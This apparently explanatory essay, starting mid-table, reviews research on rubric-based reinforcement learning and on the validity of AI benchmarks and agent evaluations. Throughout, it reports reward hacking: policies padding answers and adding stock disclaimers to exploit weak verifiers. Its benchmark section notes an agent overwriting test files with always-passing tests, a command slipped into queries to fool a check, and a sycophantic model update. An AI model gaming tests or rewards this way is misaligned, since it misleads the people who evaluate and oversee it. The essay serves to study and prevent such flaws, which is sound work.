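| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise in the share of new credits that are wrong is better evidence of exploitation than the size of that share. Some new credits would be wrong even if the policy had learned nothing, because answers vary from one checkpoint to the next and verifiers make mistakes on any text. But the share could also rise just because there were fewer real improvements left to make.

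In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept rising. So training with the weak verifier improved the policy at first, but the later gains in the verifier's reward were not real improvements by the panel's standard.

HealthBench scores, which a fourth model graded, followed a similar pattern. Under the weak verifier, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as a quarter, which doesn't match its table.) Under the strong verifier, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

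The problem persisted in larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak verifier with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and in both the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose about 25 percentage points. These models are still small by 2026 standards, and each configuration was trained only once, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

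The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100 that weighs passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak verifier 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These scores support the ranking of the two verifiers. But the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15 to 28 percent counted as exploitation under the strong verifier could be the panel's mistakes.

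A developer can't easily ask three frontier models about every criterion throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to compute, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect its answers, and calculate how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its minimum within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak verifier's reward did not indicate when to stop training.

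### Three types of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 mistaken credits from the four runs into three types. Take a criterion from one of the rubrics, that the answer states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). A verifier could wrongly credit it in any of these ways:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0 percent): the answer says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but leaves out hemodilution, and the verifier accepts the half as the whole.
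- Implicit content (34.6 percent): the answer says only that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and the verifier fills in the explanation itself.
- Imprecise matching (29.4 percent): the answer says that the body makes more blood during pregnancy, and the verifier accepts this related statement as the required one.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubric verification in general has these weaknesses. They may be right, but some of the similarity could come from the classifier, because GPT-5.4 described every mistake and a smaller version of it sorted them.

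### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even a verifier that made no mistakes could reward bad answers if the rubric described good ones poorly. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to answers from the same model before training. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

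The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During the same training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of result rubric exploitation, in which the policy meets the criteria but violates their spirit.

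However, the prompt for the judges without a rubric named conciseness and relevance as qualities to rate, asked for special attention to factual correctness, and told them to rank a long list with errors below a short accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they stress what the rubrics neglect. A prompt that stressed coverage might have produced a weaker preference for the untrained model, or none. No human raters compared the answers, so the result shows that the same models judge very differently with and without a rubric, but not that their judgments without one are closer to what patients need. The fall in factual correctness is probably the best argument that they are.

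A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong verifier, the trained policy beat the untrained model in only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without a rubric.

### Rewarding what an answer contains

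Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, made up 8.6 percent.

Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for content and one for containing no false statements, each worth 1 point. A short answer that covers four of the nine topics and makes no errors scores 5 out of 10. A longer answer that covers six topics and makes three false statements scores 6. The longer answer loses 1 point for its first false statement and nothing for the other two, so once an answer has an error, adding more claims can raise its score but not lower it.

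In the medical run with the strong verifier, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives a gain of about 13.4 points from presence criteria and a loss of about 0.2 from absence criteria. Among the presence criteria, safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A policy can meet such a criterion by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor, without assessing the risks any more carefully.

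The answers may also be long because mentioning more points is an easy way to improve the odds of meeting criteria the model can't see. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel gave its answers a reward of 0.75. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak verifier never got above 0.38. The untrained model could therefore already meet most of the criteria if it knew what they were, so much of what training has to teach is probably which points an unseen rubric is likely to contain.

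All this evidence on rubric design is correlational, because nobody trained a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria to see whether the problem went away. When answers to the same prompt met more presence criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). But the proportion of claims that were false did not correlate with the number of presence criteria met, so the additional false claims don't clearly show that the model had become more careless.

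Mahmoud and colleagues also evaluated the trained policy on HealthBench, where presence criteria have only 76.1 percent of the weight. The overall rating without a rubric fell by just 0.24 points. They describe this as consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but that balance can't explain the small drop, because the policy had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics as before and the judges didn't see HealthBench's rubrics. The shorter answers on HealthBench, at 3,444 characters, seem a likelier reason.

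An older experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, who removed parts of the rubrics before training, comes closest to a controlled test. The policy scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench with or without the criteria that describe pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a language model to anticipate which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfall criteria it writes may be too vague to help. The bicarbonate rubric supports this, since its only pitfall is failing to mention something, which makes it effectively a presence criterion. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to presence, so it may be poor at detecting the mistakes that pitfall criteria prevent. Simply adding negative criteria may not be enough, but this experiment doesn't rule out that well-chosen ones would help.

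### Is verifier error contamination, and are missing criteria deficiency?

Mahmoud and colleagues describe verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. Treating these as contamination and deficiency, respectively, is an interpretation, though a fairly natural one. A verifier that credits an answer for being on the right topic contaminates the score, and a rubric that doesn't penalize most false statements makes the score deficient. The interpretation also fits because the two problems need different fixes. A better verifier removes mistaken credits but can't penalize an error that no criterion mentions.

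The verifier's most common mistake, at 32.9 percent of all cases, is accepting an answer that meets only one of two required conditions. If the verifier regularly ignores the second condition, the score in effect leaves it out, which is deficiency. A verifier that makes random mistakes is merely unreliable. The exploitation rate doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones, although a policy can only learn to exploit the systematic kind.

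Rubrics can be contaminated too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires each of two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice, and a third requires a section with a particular title. Even a perfect verifier would reward answers for meeting these criteria, though none of them is useful to a parent or doctor.

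So either fault can arise in either place:

| | Deficiency | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Ignores the second half of a two-part criterion | Credits an answer for being on the right topic |
| Rubric | Has no penalty for most false statements | Requires an exact phrase that readers don't need |

A rubric that rewards dozens of separate facts but not conciseness tends to give longer answers higher scores, so length contaminates the scores even though no criterion mentions it.

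### Adding a known bias to the judge

In an ordinary training run, the verifier may have many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a contaminant on purpose. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer on the rubric and a second judge only checks for an irrelevant feature. The training reward is

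biased reward = clean reward + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the biased reward while the experimenters track the clean one. They date the start of hacking to the point where the two rewards have clearly separated and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

They tried four features on two tasks. The scores in the table are from IFBench for instruction following and from HealthBench for health advice.

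| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Warm closing phrases | No hacking | Not given |
| Health advice | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
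| Health advice | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health advice | Three-part format | No hacking | Not given |

Training on the clean reward alone raised the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six hacked policies scored lower than the policies trained this way. In health advice, two of them still scored higher than the untrained model, so contamination can reduce the benefit of training without eliminating it.

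Unlike the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, these runs provide causal evidence, because only the bonus differs between the clean run and the others. They also show that a policy does not always exploit a contaminant. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the policy produced the feature too rarely to have much chance of discovering the bonus. It might have done so in a longer run.

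How soon hacking began depended on how the feature related to success early in training. In each task, the features that appeared relatively more often in successful answers led to hacking sooner, while self-praise, which appeared mostly in unsuccessful ones, took longest. The CHERRL results suggest that irrelevant features that correlate with real quality, as reply length might for the refund agent, may be among the first that training exploits. But there were only six runs, and even the features exploited earliest were barely associated with success.

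Wang and colleagues tested one bias at a time on a small model. Their bonus was large relative to the clean score of 0.5 that they used as the threshold for success. With a bonus of 0.3, features less associated with success still took longer to exploit. The clean reward also comes from a language model, so "clean" means only that nobody added a bonus to it.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because it rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Many rubrics contain a general criterion such as "well-organized", which a model can meet by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content.

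At each training step, Rubric Dropout randomly selects some of the rubric's criteria and ignores the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is selected, while an answer that is good in many respects scores fairly well under any selection. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

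Researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to new prompts from two benchmarks. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak, and late in training every answer reached the length limit.

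The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

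The results are fairly convincing in science but less so in medicine. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped, which averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The second score is no better than training without dropout, and the gap between the runs is larger than any gain in medicine.

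Dropout also slows the decline more than it raises the peak. The 8-billion-parameter medical model's best score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. In science, training without dropout peaked at 67.5, compared with a score of 57.4 later in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore more useful to a developer who doesn't know where the peak is. A developer who can occasionally consult a stronger judge would do better to stop near the peak than to train for 600 steps with dropout.

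The share of criteria dropped also matters. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, dropping 60 percent of them gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. A rival method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ did even worse, at 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may concentrate optimization pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

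Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear together only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the requirement 50 percent of the time. Block dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they report. The largest gain came from the later pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the earlier pair, independent dropout scored higher (26.2 versus 25.1).

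*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training and notes that methods applied during training don't fix defects in the rubric itself. Dropout can reduce the reward for exploiting a badly worded criterion, but it can't add a missing one. If no criterion penalizes false statements, no random selection of criteria will.

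## How can the faults be detected in an existing score?

A missing criterion is hard to notice because the score itself does not show the omission. An irrelevant feature that raises the score is easier to find. This difference follows from the two sets of weights in Brogden and Taylor's scheme, where v is what an element of performance is worth and w is how much it raises the score.

A tester can estimate w by changing one feature of an output, keeping the rest fixed and measuring any change in the score. Such experiments cannot estimate v, because v is a judgment about the task. That judgment is usually easy for a suspected contaminant, since few people would argue that padding, for example, is worth anything. The tester can also search past results for features that are associated with high scores and then test each one, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with length and jargon.

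Examining a score alone won't reveal an omitted element, because the score is the same with or without it. The tester needs a source outside the score, such as the task's instructions, people who know the work, a different measure or results from actual use. Once the tester has identified the element, testing for the omission is simple. Hua and colleagues knew from the instructions that the uploaded rows had to match users.csv, so they altered the rows and found that the tests still passed.

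### Asking a panel which criteria are essential

C. H. Lawshe proposed a way to use expert judgment in the journal *Personnel Psychology* in 1975. Each judge on a panel says whether a criterion is essential to the task. If n of N judges say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

With five judges, five votes give a ratio of +1, four give 0.6 and three give 0.2. Two votes give −0.2, one gives −0.6 and none gives −1. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply the ratio to rubrics for AI systems and add several measures of their own. An invented rubric for the refund agent shows how they work:

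| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes out of 5 | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the request correctly | 2 | 5 | +1.0 |
| Protects other customers' data | 1 | 4 | +0.6 |
| Is polite | 3 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Has at least 200 words | 4 | 0 | −1.0 |

The rubric's average ratio is 0.2, and the panel has clearly identified the length criterion as a problem. But the judges vote only on criteria already in the rubric. A rubric containing only the first criterion would have a perfect average of +1, even though it would do nothing to protect anyone's data.

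To find omissions, Aich and colleagues have the panel list the task's objectives without seeing the rubric and give each one a weight. The panel then rates how well each criterion serves each objective. Coverage is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the objectives' weights and the attention the rubric gives them. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap.

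Suppose the panel splits its weight equally between correct decisions and data protection, but the rubric rewards only correct decisions. Coverage is then 0.69 even though the rubric omits half of what matters, so it can't be read as a percentage. Adding a length criterion leaves coverage at 0.69, because length serves neither objective. Aich and colleagues measure such additions separately as contamination, the share of the rubric's weight on background or irrelevant matters. In the table, contamination would be 40 percent if the panel classes length as irrelevant.

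The last group of measures concerns the weights. Weight ordering is the rank correlation between the criteria's weights and their content validity ratios. In the table it is −0.8, which means that criteria with higher ratios tend to have lower weights. Another measure is the largest share of the points that an answer can keep after failing one criterion with a positive ratio. Here an answer that reveals another customer's address keeps 90 percent.

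### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A low number tells a rubric's designer that something is wrong but not what to fix, so Aich and colleagues also drew up a list of nine failure types. Human experts criticized 85 rubrics over four rounds, a language model proposed categories from the first criticisms, and the experts revised the list until new rubrics stopped producing new types. The last column of this table is an interpretation in the terms of personnel psychology:

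| Failure type | What is wrong with the rubric | Closest fault |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | Random error |
| Ungrounded verification | Demands correct facts but gives nothing to check them against | Random error |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one pass-or-fail item | Random error |
| Missing criteria | Never checks something the task requires | Deficiency |
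| Rigid | Demands one format or method where the task allows several | Contamination |
| Redundant criteria | Scores the same behavior twice | Contamination (excess weight) |
| Misaligned | Grades an objective the task didn't set | Contamination |
| Hackable | Gives top marks for keywords, length or counts | Both |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Lets minor criteria make up for failing an essential one | Both |

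Aich and colleagues classify the first three types under reliability, because different graders may apply such criteria differently. These types can also allow contamination. A judge who has to decide what "clear" means may consistently take it to mean long or full of lists.

### Damaging rubrics on purpose

To test whether their measures respond to these failures, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks. They made copies of the rubrics, each with one known type of damage. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a criterion hackable by replacing the real requirement with a surface feature such as a keyword or a minimum length.

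They applied eight of the nine types of damage to half the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 damaged copies. They also damaged a quarter or three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics, which gave another 240 copies, for a total of 720. They tested the ninth type, bad weighting, separately. GPT-5.5 then applied 17 measures to the originals and the copies.

The content validity ratio was good at detecting damaged criteria. The average ratio fell by 2.83 standard deviations when half the criteria became hackable, and it also fell sharply for rigid and misaligned criteria. It fell further when more of the criteria were damaged, so the size of the fall gives some idea of severity.

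The measures closest to deficiency and contamination did less well. Coverage fell by 0.38 standard deviations when criteria were missing and by the same amount when they were rigid or hackable, so low coverage doesn't specifically indicate missing criteria. The measure called contamination did not change significantly for any of the eight types of damage. One possible reason is that the instructions for several types required the model to keep the new criteria superficially on topic, and a criterion can be on topic and still reward the wrong thing.

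One measure, the rubric's average relevance, even moved in the wrong direction. It rose by 1.50 standard deviations when separate criteria were merged into compound ones, because a compound criterion touches more of the task. Aich and colleagues warn that a procedure that writes rubrics to maximize average relevance would increasingly produce compound criteria.

On tasks it had not seen, a simple classifier trained on the 17 measures correctly named the type of damage in 75.0 percent of the 480 copies with half their criteria damaged. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. When the classifier was wrong, it usually confused similar types, such as rigid and misaligned. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7 percent of the time when it read the task and the rubric and named the problem directly.

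The comparison favors the classifier in two ways. The classifier worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude saw only the rubric it was judging. Claude also had to judge the 60 undamaged rubrics, and it correctly answered "none" for only 18 percent of them. Its accuracy on the damaged rubrics alone works out to about 61 percent.

Access to the original rubric matters most for detecting omissions. The clearest sign of missing criteria was that the rubric had about seven fewer than before, which a user can't see without knowing the original number. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing a rubric without its original would require norms from a large population of rubrics. Until someone collects these norms, the 75.0 percent accuracy shows that different kinds of damage have different detectable effects, but users should not expect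 the same accuracy on an unfamiliar rubric.

Detecting bad weighting requires its own measures. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to others without changing the wording, only coverage, whose formula uses the weights, responded among the 17 measures. The contamination measure also uses the weights but did not respond. Weight ordering, a separate measure, fell from an average of 0.19 to −0.52 at the lowest level of damage.

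Aich and colleagues also tested weight ordering on undamaged rubrics written by experts. They could calculate the correlation between the experts' weights and the panel's ratios for 48 rubrics, and it averaged a modest +0.195. In the other 12, the panel gave every criterion the same ratio. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48, so in those 10 the experts had tended to put more weight on criteria that the panel considered less essential.

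Ten may be no more than chance would produce. The rubrics average about 15 criteria, and if those criteria were a random sample with a true correlation of 0.2, the measured correlation would be negative in roughly a quarter of rubrics. A negative value can also occur without a fault in the rubric. If a designer splits correct decisions into five criteria worth 1 point each and gives politeness a single criterion worth 3, each essential criterion has a lower weight than politeness, but together they contribute 5 points to its 3.

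### What a simulated panel leaves unproved

GPT-5.5 simulated the panel in this research. For each task, it invented five suitable experts and voted in the role of each one. The experts for a review of emergency heart care included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist. Aich and colleagues write of an "expert panel", and a reader of the abstract could easily miss that it contained no people.

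Lawshe's ratio is stronger evidence when the panelists judge independently. Five cardiologists who separately call a criterion essential each draw on their own experience, but if one model plays all five roles, its answers may amount to one opinion counted five times. The ratio would be +1 in both cases.

Aich and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three other models, two from Anthropic and one from Google. The average ratio again fell sharply for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.5. However, Gehrmann's comparison of AI judges showed that models can agree with one another more than people do without being more accurate. Aich and colleagues don't report weight ordering for the three models, so the finding of 10 rubrics with backward weights comes from GPT-5.5 alone.

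Human experts chose the weights in those rubrics, and a model's judgment differed from theirs. The experts may have been careless, or the model may be wrong about what matters in the job. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct, and I would not assume the model is right. A panel of real practitioners could settle the question for these 10 rubrics at fairly small cost.

The study also doesn't test whether the measures matter for AI systems. Nobody trained a model on rubrics with high and low coverage to see which produced better answers, although Aich and colleagues suggest a similar experiment. The model that looked for omissions worked from the task's instructions, so it could miss something that only people in the trade would know. It might still point out that a refund agent should protect customer data, even if the instructions don't say so.

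### Agents that do nothing

An easier test is to run a useless agent through a benchmark and see what it scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the result for τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38 percent of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking records stay unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38 percent, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent.

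When an agent should refuse a customer's request, leaving the records unchanged is the right outcome, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent looked up the rules or told the customer anything. This deficiency also contaminates comparisons between agents, because one that crashes or gives up gets the same credit as one that correctly refuses.

The fault also makes the real agent's score hard to interpret. An agent that scored 35 percent could have passed 92 percent of the impossible requests and none of the others, or failed every impossible request and completed 56 percent of the others. Reporting the two groups separately would remove the ambiguity, but the designers would still need to check that the agent had a reason to refuse.

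Useless strategies other than doing nothing can also earn credit. Zhu and colleagues also describe an agent that prints the whole database and so passes the few τ-bench tasks that check only whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the AI judge accepted an empty answer where the correct answer was "N/A". In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100 percent without doing the work.

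These findings come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues wrote for people who build or use agent benchmarks. One item is for designers to publish the results of trivial agents. Of the ten popular benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in how they determined success, and seven had flaws in the tasks or their setup. They assessed the versions available at the time, and the designers may have fixed some of the flaws since.

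The checklist also recommends the opposite check, running an automatic solver that should get full marks. If it doesn't, the tasks or the tests are broken. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Rerunning a solver would probably have exposed this. It would have missed the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, because the original developers' fix passes tests written around it. To find those, the tester needs a second correct solution that works differently.

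A score of zero for a trivial agent shows only that the benchmark doesn't reward that agent. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, a do-nothing agent scores 0 percent, but Zhu and colleagues use an estimate that 11.65 percent of the reference answers are wrong. The APEX-SWE upload task would also fail a do-nothing agent, which leaves no file, but its tests accept altered rows. Testing with nearly correct outputs reveals more than testing with empty ones, although such outputs are harder to design.

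In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, an agent was supposed to extract information by making a database pause. The test checked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, whether or not the database ran it. Zhu and colleagues report that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5 percent. Running a do-nothing agent on the benchmark would not have revealed the flaw, because such an agent never writes the command.

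### Comparing a score with other scores

A user who can't examine a benchmark's tests may still be able to compare its results with those of other benchmarks. Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their rankings should also be more similar to each other than either is to the ranking from a benchmark of something else, such as geography. This is discriminant validity, and without it the two mathematics benchmarks may be measuring only a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

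Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, explains how a latent factor model tests both. For each AI model,

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of factors, which are capabilities that nobody can observe directly. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each score, and e is error specific to each benchmark. Software estimates the loadings from the correlations among the scores. If the mathematics benchmarks load heavily on one factor and the geography benchmark loads on it much less, this supports the claim that the factor is mathematical ability.

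Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Almost all the subtasks correlated with one another. The average correlation was 0.64, and the highest, 0.93, was between two subtasks that both involve recalling details from a list. In a standard five-factor model, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks.

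This makes it harder to claim that the subtasks measure separate abilities. The main factor also correlated with the number of parameters in the models (R² = 0.47, meaning that size accounts for 47 percent of the factor's variance), and Kearns regards it as a proxy for size. Alternatively, larger models may be better at most kinds of reasoning. In that case size is a cause of the ability, not a contaminant, and removing its influence from the scores would remove part of what they should measure. The correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

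Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size affects the capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model, the dominant factor splits into two, which account for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance, and a third factor accounts for 14 percent. A version with the curve but without size split the variance in almost the same way (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the curve seems to cause the split. The new factors still correlate with size.

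The models in the sample are not independent either. Ilić and Gignac studied an earlier version of the same leaderboard and cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. Kearns kept all 4,395 models with complete results. If many of them are slight variations on one another, the effective sample is much smaller.

Even a perfect factor analysis would not detect faults that the benchmarks share. Suppose two benchmarks for refund agents both score agents on correct decisions and reply length but ignore data protection. They will rank every agent identically, with a correlation of 1, although each has a correlation of only 0.50 with real performance. An analyst would find one strong factor and might name it "customer service ability".

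Disagreement between benchmarks is often more informative than agreement. If a third benchmark counts only correct decisions, its correlation with the first two is 0.71, and someone may ask what else the first two measure. But the factor model would not show which of the three is at fault. A benchmark of data protection alone would have a correlation of 0 with all three and look like an outlier, although only it measures what the others omit.

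### Do scores predict results in use?

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome that people care about. The Navy's study of combat pilots tested this, with discouraging results. To run an equivalent test for AI systems, evaluators would record a group of models' benchmark scores, put the models to work, and see whether the higher scorers do the work better.

METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions comes close. But the maintainers reviewed the same changes that the tests had graded, so the result shows how well a pass on SWE-bench Verified agrees with maintainers' decisions about those changes. It doesn't show whether a model with a higher score would do better on later work in a different project.

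In a thesis, Kearns tested a narrower kind of prediction, withholding each of the 19 subtasks in turn and predicting models' scores on it from capabilities estimated on the other 18. Kearns fitted the predictions to the weakest 80 percent of results and tested them on the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone.

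The pattern of a model's scores therefore seems to contain information that the model's size doesn't. The advantage over the earlier method is much less certain, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.637) and about 70 percent of it comes from one subtask. Both methods predict one set of multiple-choice questions from others in the same collection. A contaminant shared by the whole collection, such as skill at multiple-choice formats, would improve these predictions but worsen predictions of real work.

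One of several practical problems for a proper study of results in use is the small number of systems. METR's maintainers reviewed work by five models, and with only five, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A score with a true correlation of 0.5 would usually fail this test, as would a score with no true correlation.

Companies also tend to deploy only models that score well, which hides part of the relationship between scores and real performance. Suppose a score correlates 0.5 with real performance across all models, but the deployed models have only half the usual spread of scores. Under the standard formula for this effect, the correlation among the deployed models falls to 0.28. An analyst might conclude that the benchmark is nearly useless, even though it worked fairly well for screening out bad models.

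The outcome used to check a score can have the same faults as the score. If a judge rewards flattery and the company measures success by customers' thumbs-up ratings, the scores and ratings may agree closely because customers like flattery too. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had this weakness. An outcome that customers don't rate, such as whether a refund had to be reversed, would be a better check on a score that may reward pleasing customers.

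### Applying the tests to one score

Applied to the refund agent's original score, each test would find a different part of the problem:

| Test | Reward for length | Missing data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pad a reply without changing its substance | Finds it | Misses it |
| Put another customer's address in a reply | Misses it | Finds it, if someone thinks to try |
| Panel votes on the existing criteria | Finds it | Misses it |
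| Panel lists objectives, then checks coverage | Misses it | Finds it, if the panel lists data protection |
| Run a do-nothing agent | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare with a similar benchmark | Misses it if both reward length | Misses it if both omit data protection |
| Follow the agents in use | Shows poor prediction but not the cause | Shows it only if leaks come to light |

Testing the do-nothing agent reveals neither fault, because an empty reply earns no points for length or for a decision. A trivial agent that sent 500 words of pleasant filler would earn points, which would show that the score rewards length. Choosing a trivial agent therefore requires a guess about the fault, as does choosing how to alter a reply.

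The first two tests take little effort and give clear results, so it makes sense to start with them. A panel takes more work, but it can suggest what else to alter. The last test can still reveal an element that neither the tester nor the panel has thought of, if the shop records the harm. A customer whose address went to a stranger may never find out, and the shop's figures would then show a correct refund and a satisfied customer.

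## How can criteria be written before a benchmark is built?

Most ways of checking a finished score find only the faults that somebody already suspects. Designers can prevent some faults by working out what a good result is before they write any test items. According to the National Research Council, psychologists and their clients mostly used convenient measures instead, such as training grades. Rains Wallace complained in 1965 that they concentrated "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate". Benchmark designers do the same when they start from whatever dataset is available.

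A more careful procedure has nine steps, which come from several fields:

| Step | What the designer does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Writes down the conclusion that a high score should support | Validity theory |
| 2. Work | Lists the tasks and what they require | Job analysis |
| 3. Outcomes | Lists results the work must produce and must never produce | Critical incidents |
| 4. Evidence | Decides what observation would show each outcome | Evidence-centered design |
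| 5. Tasks | Chooses tasks that represent the work | Test blueprints |
| 6. Scoring rules | Defines what passes and what fails | Hands-on job tests |
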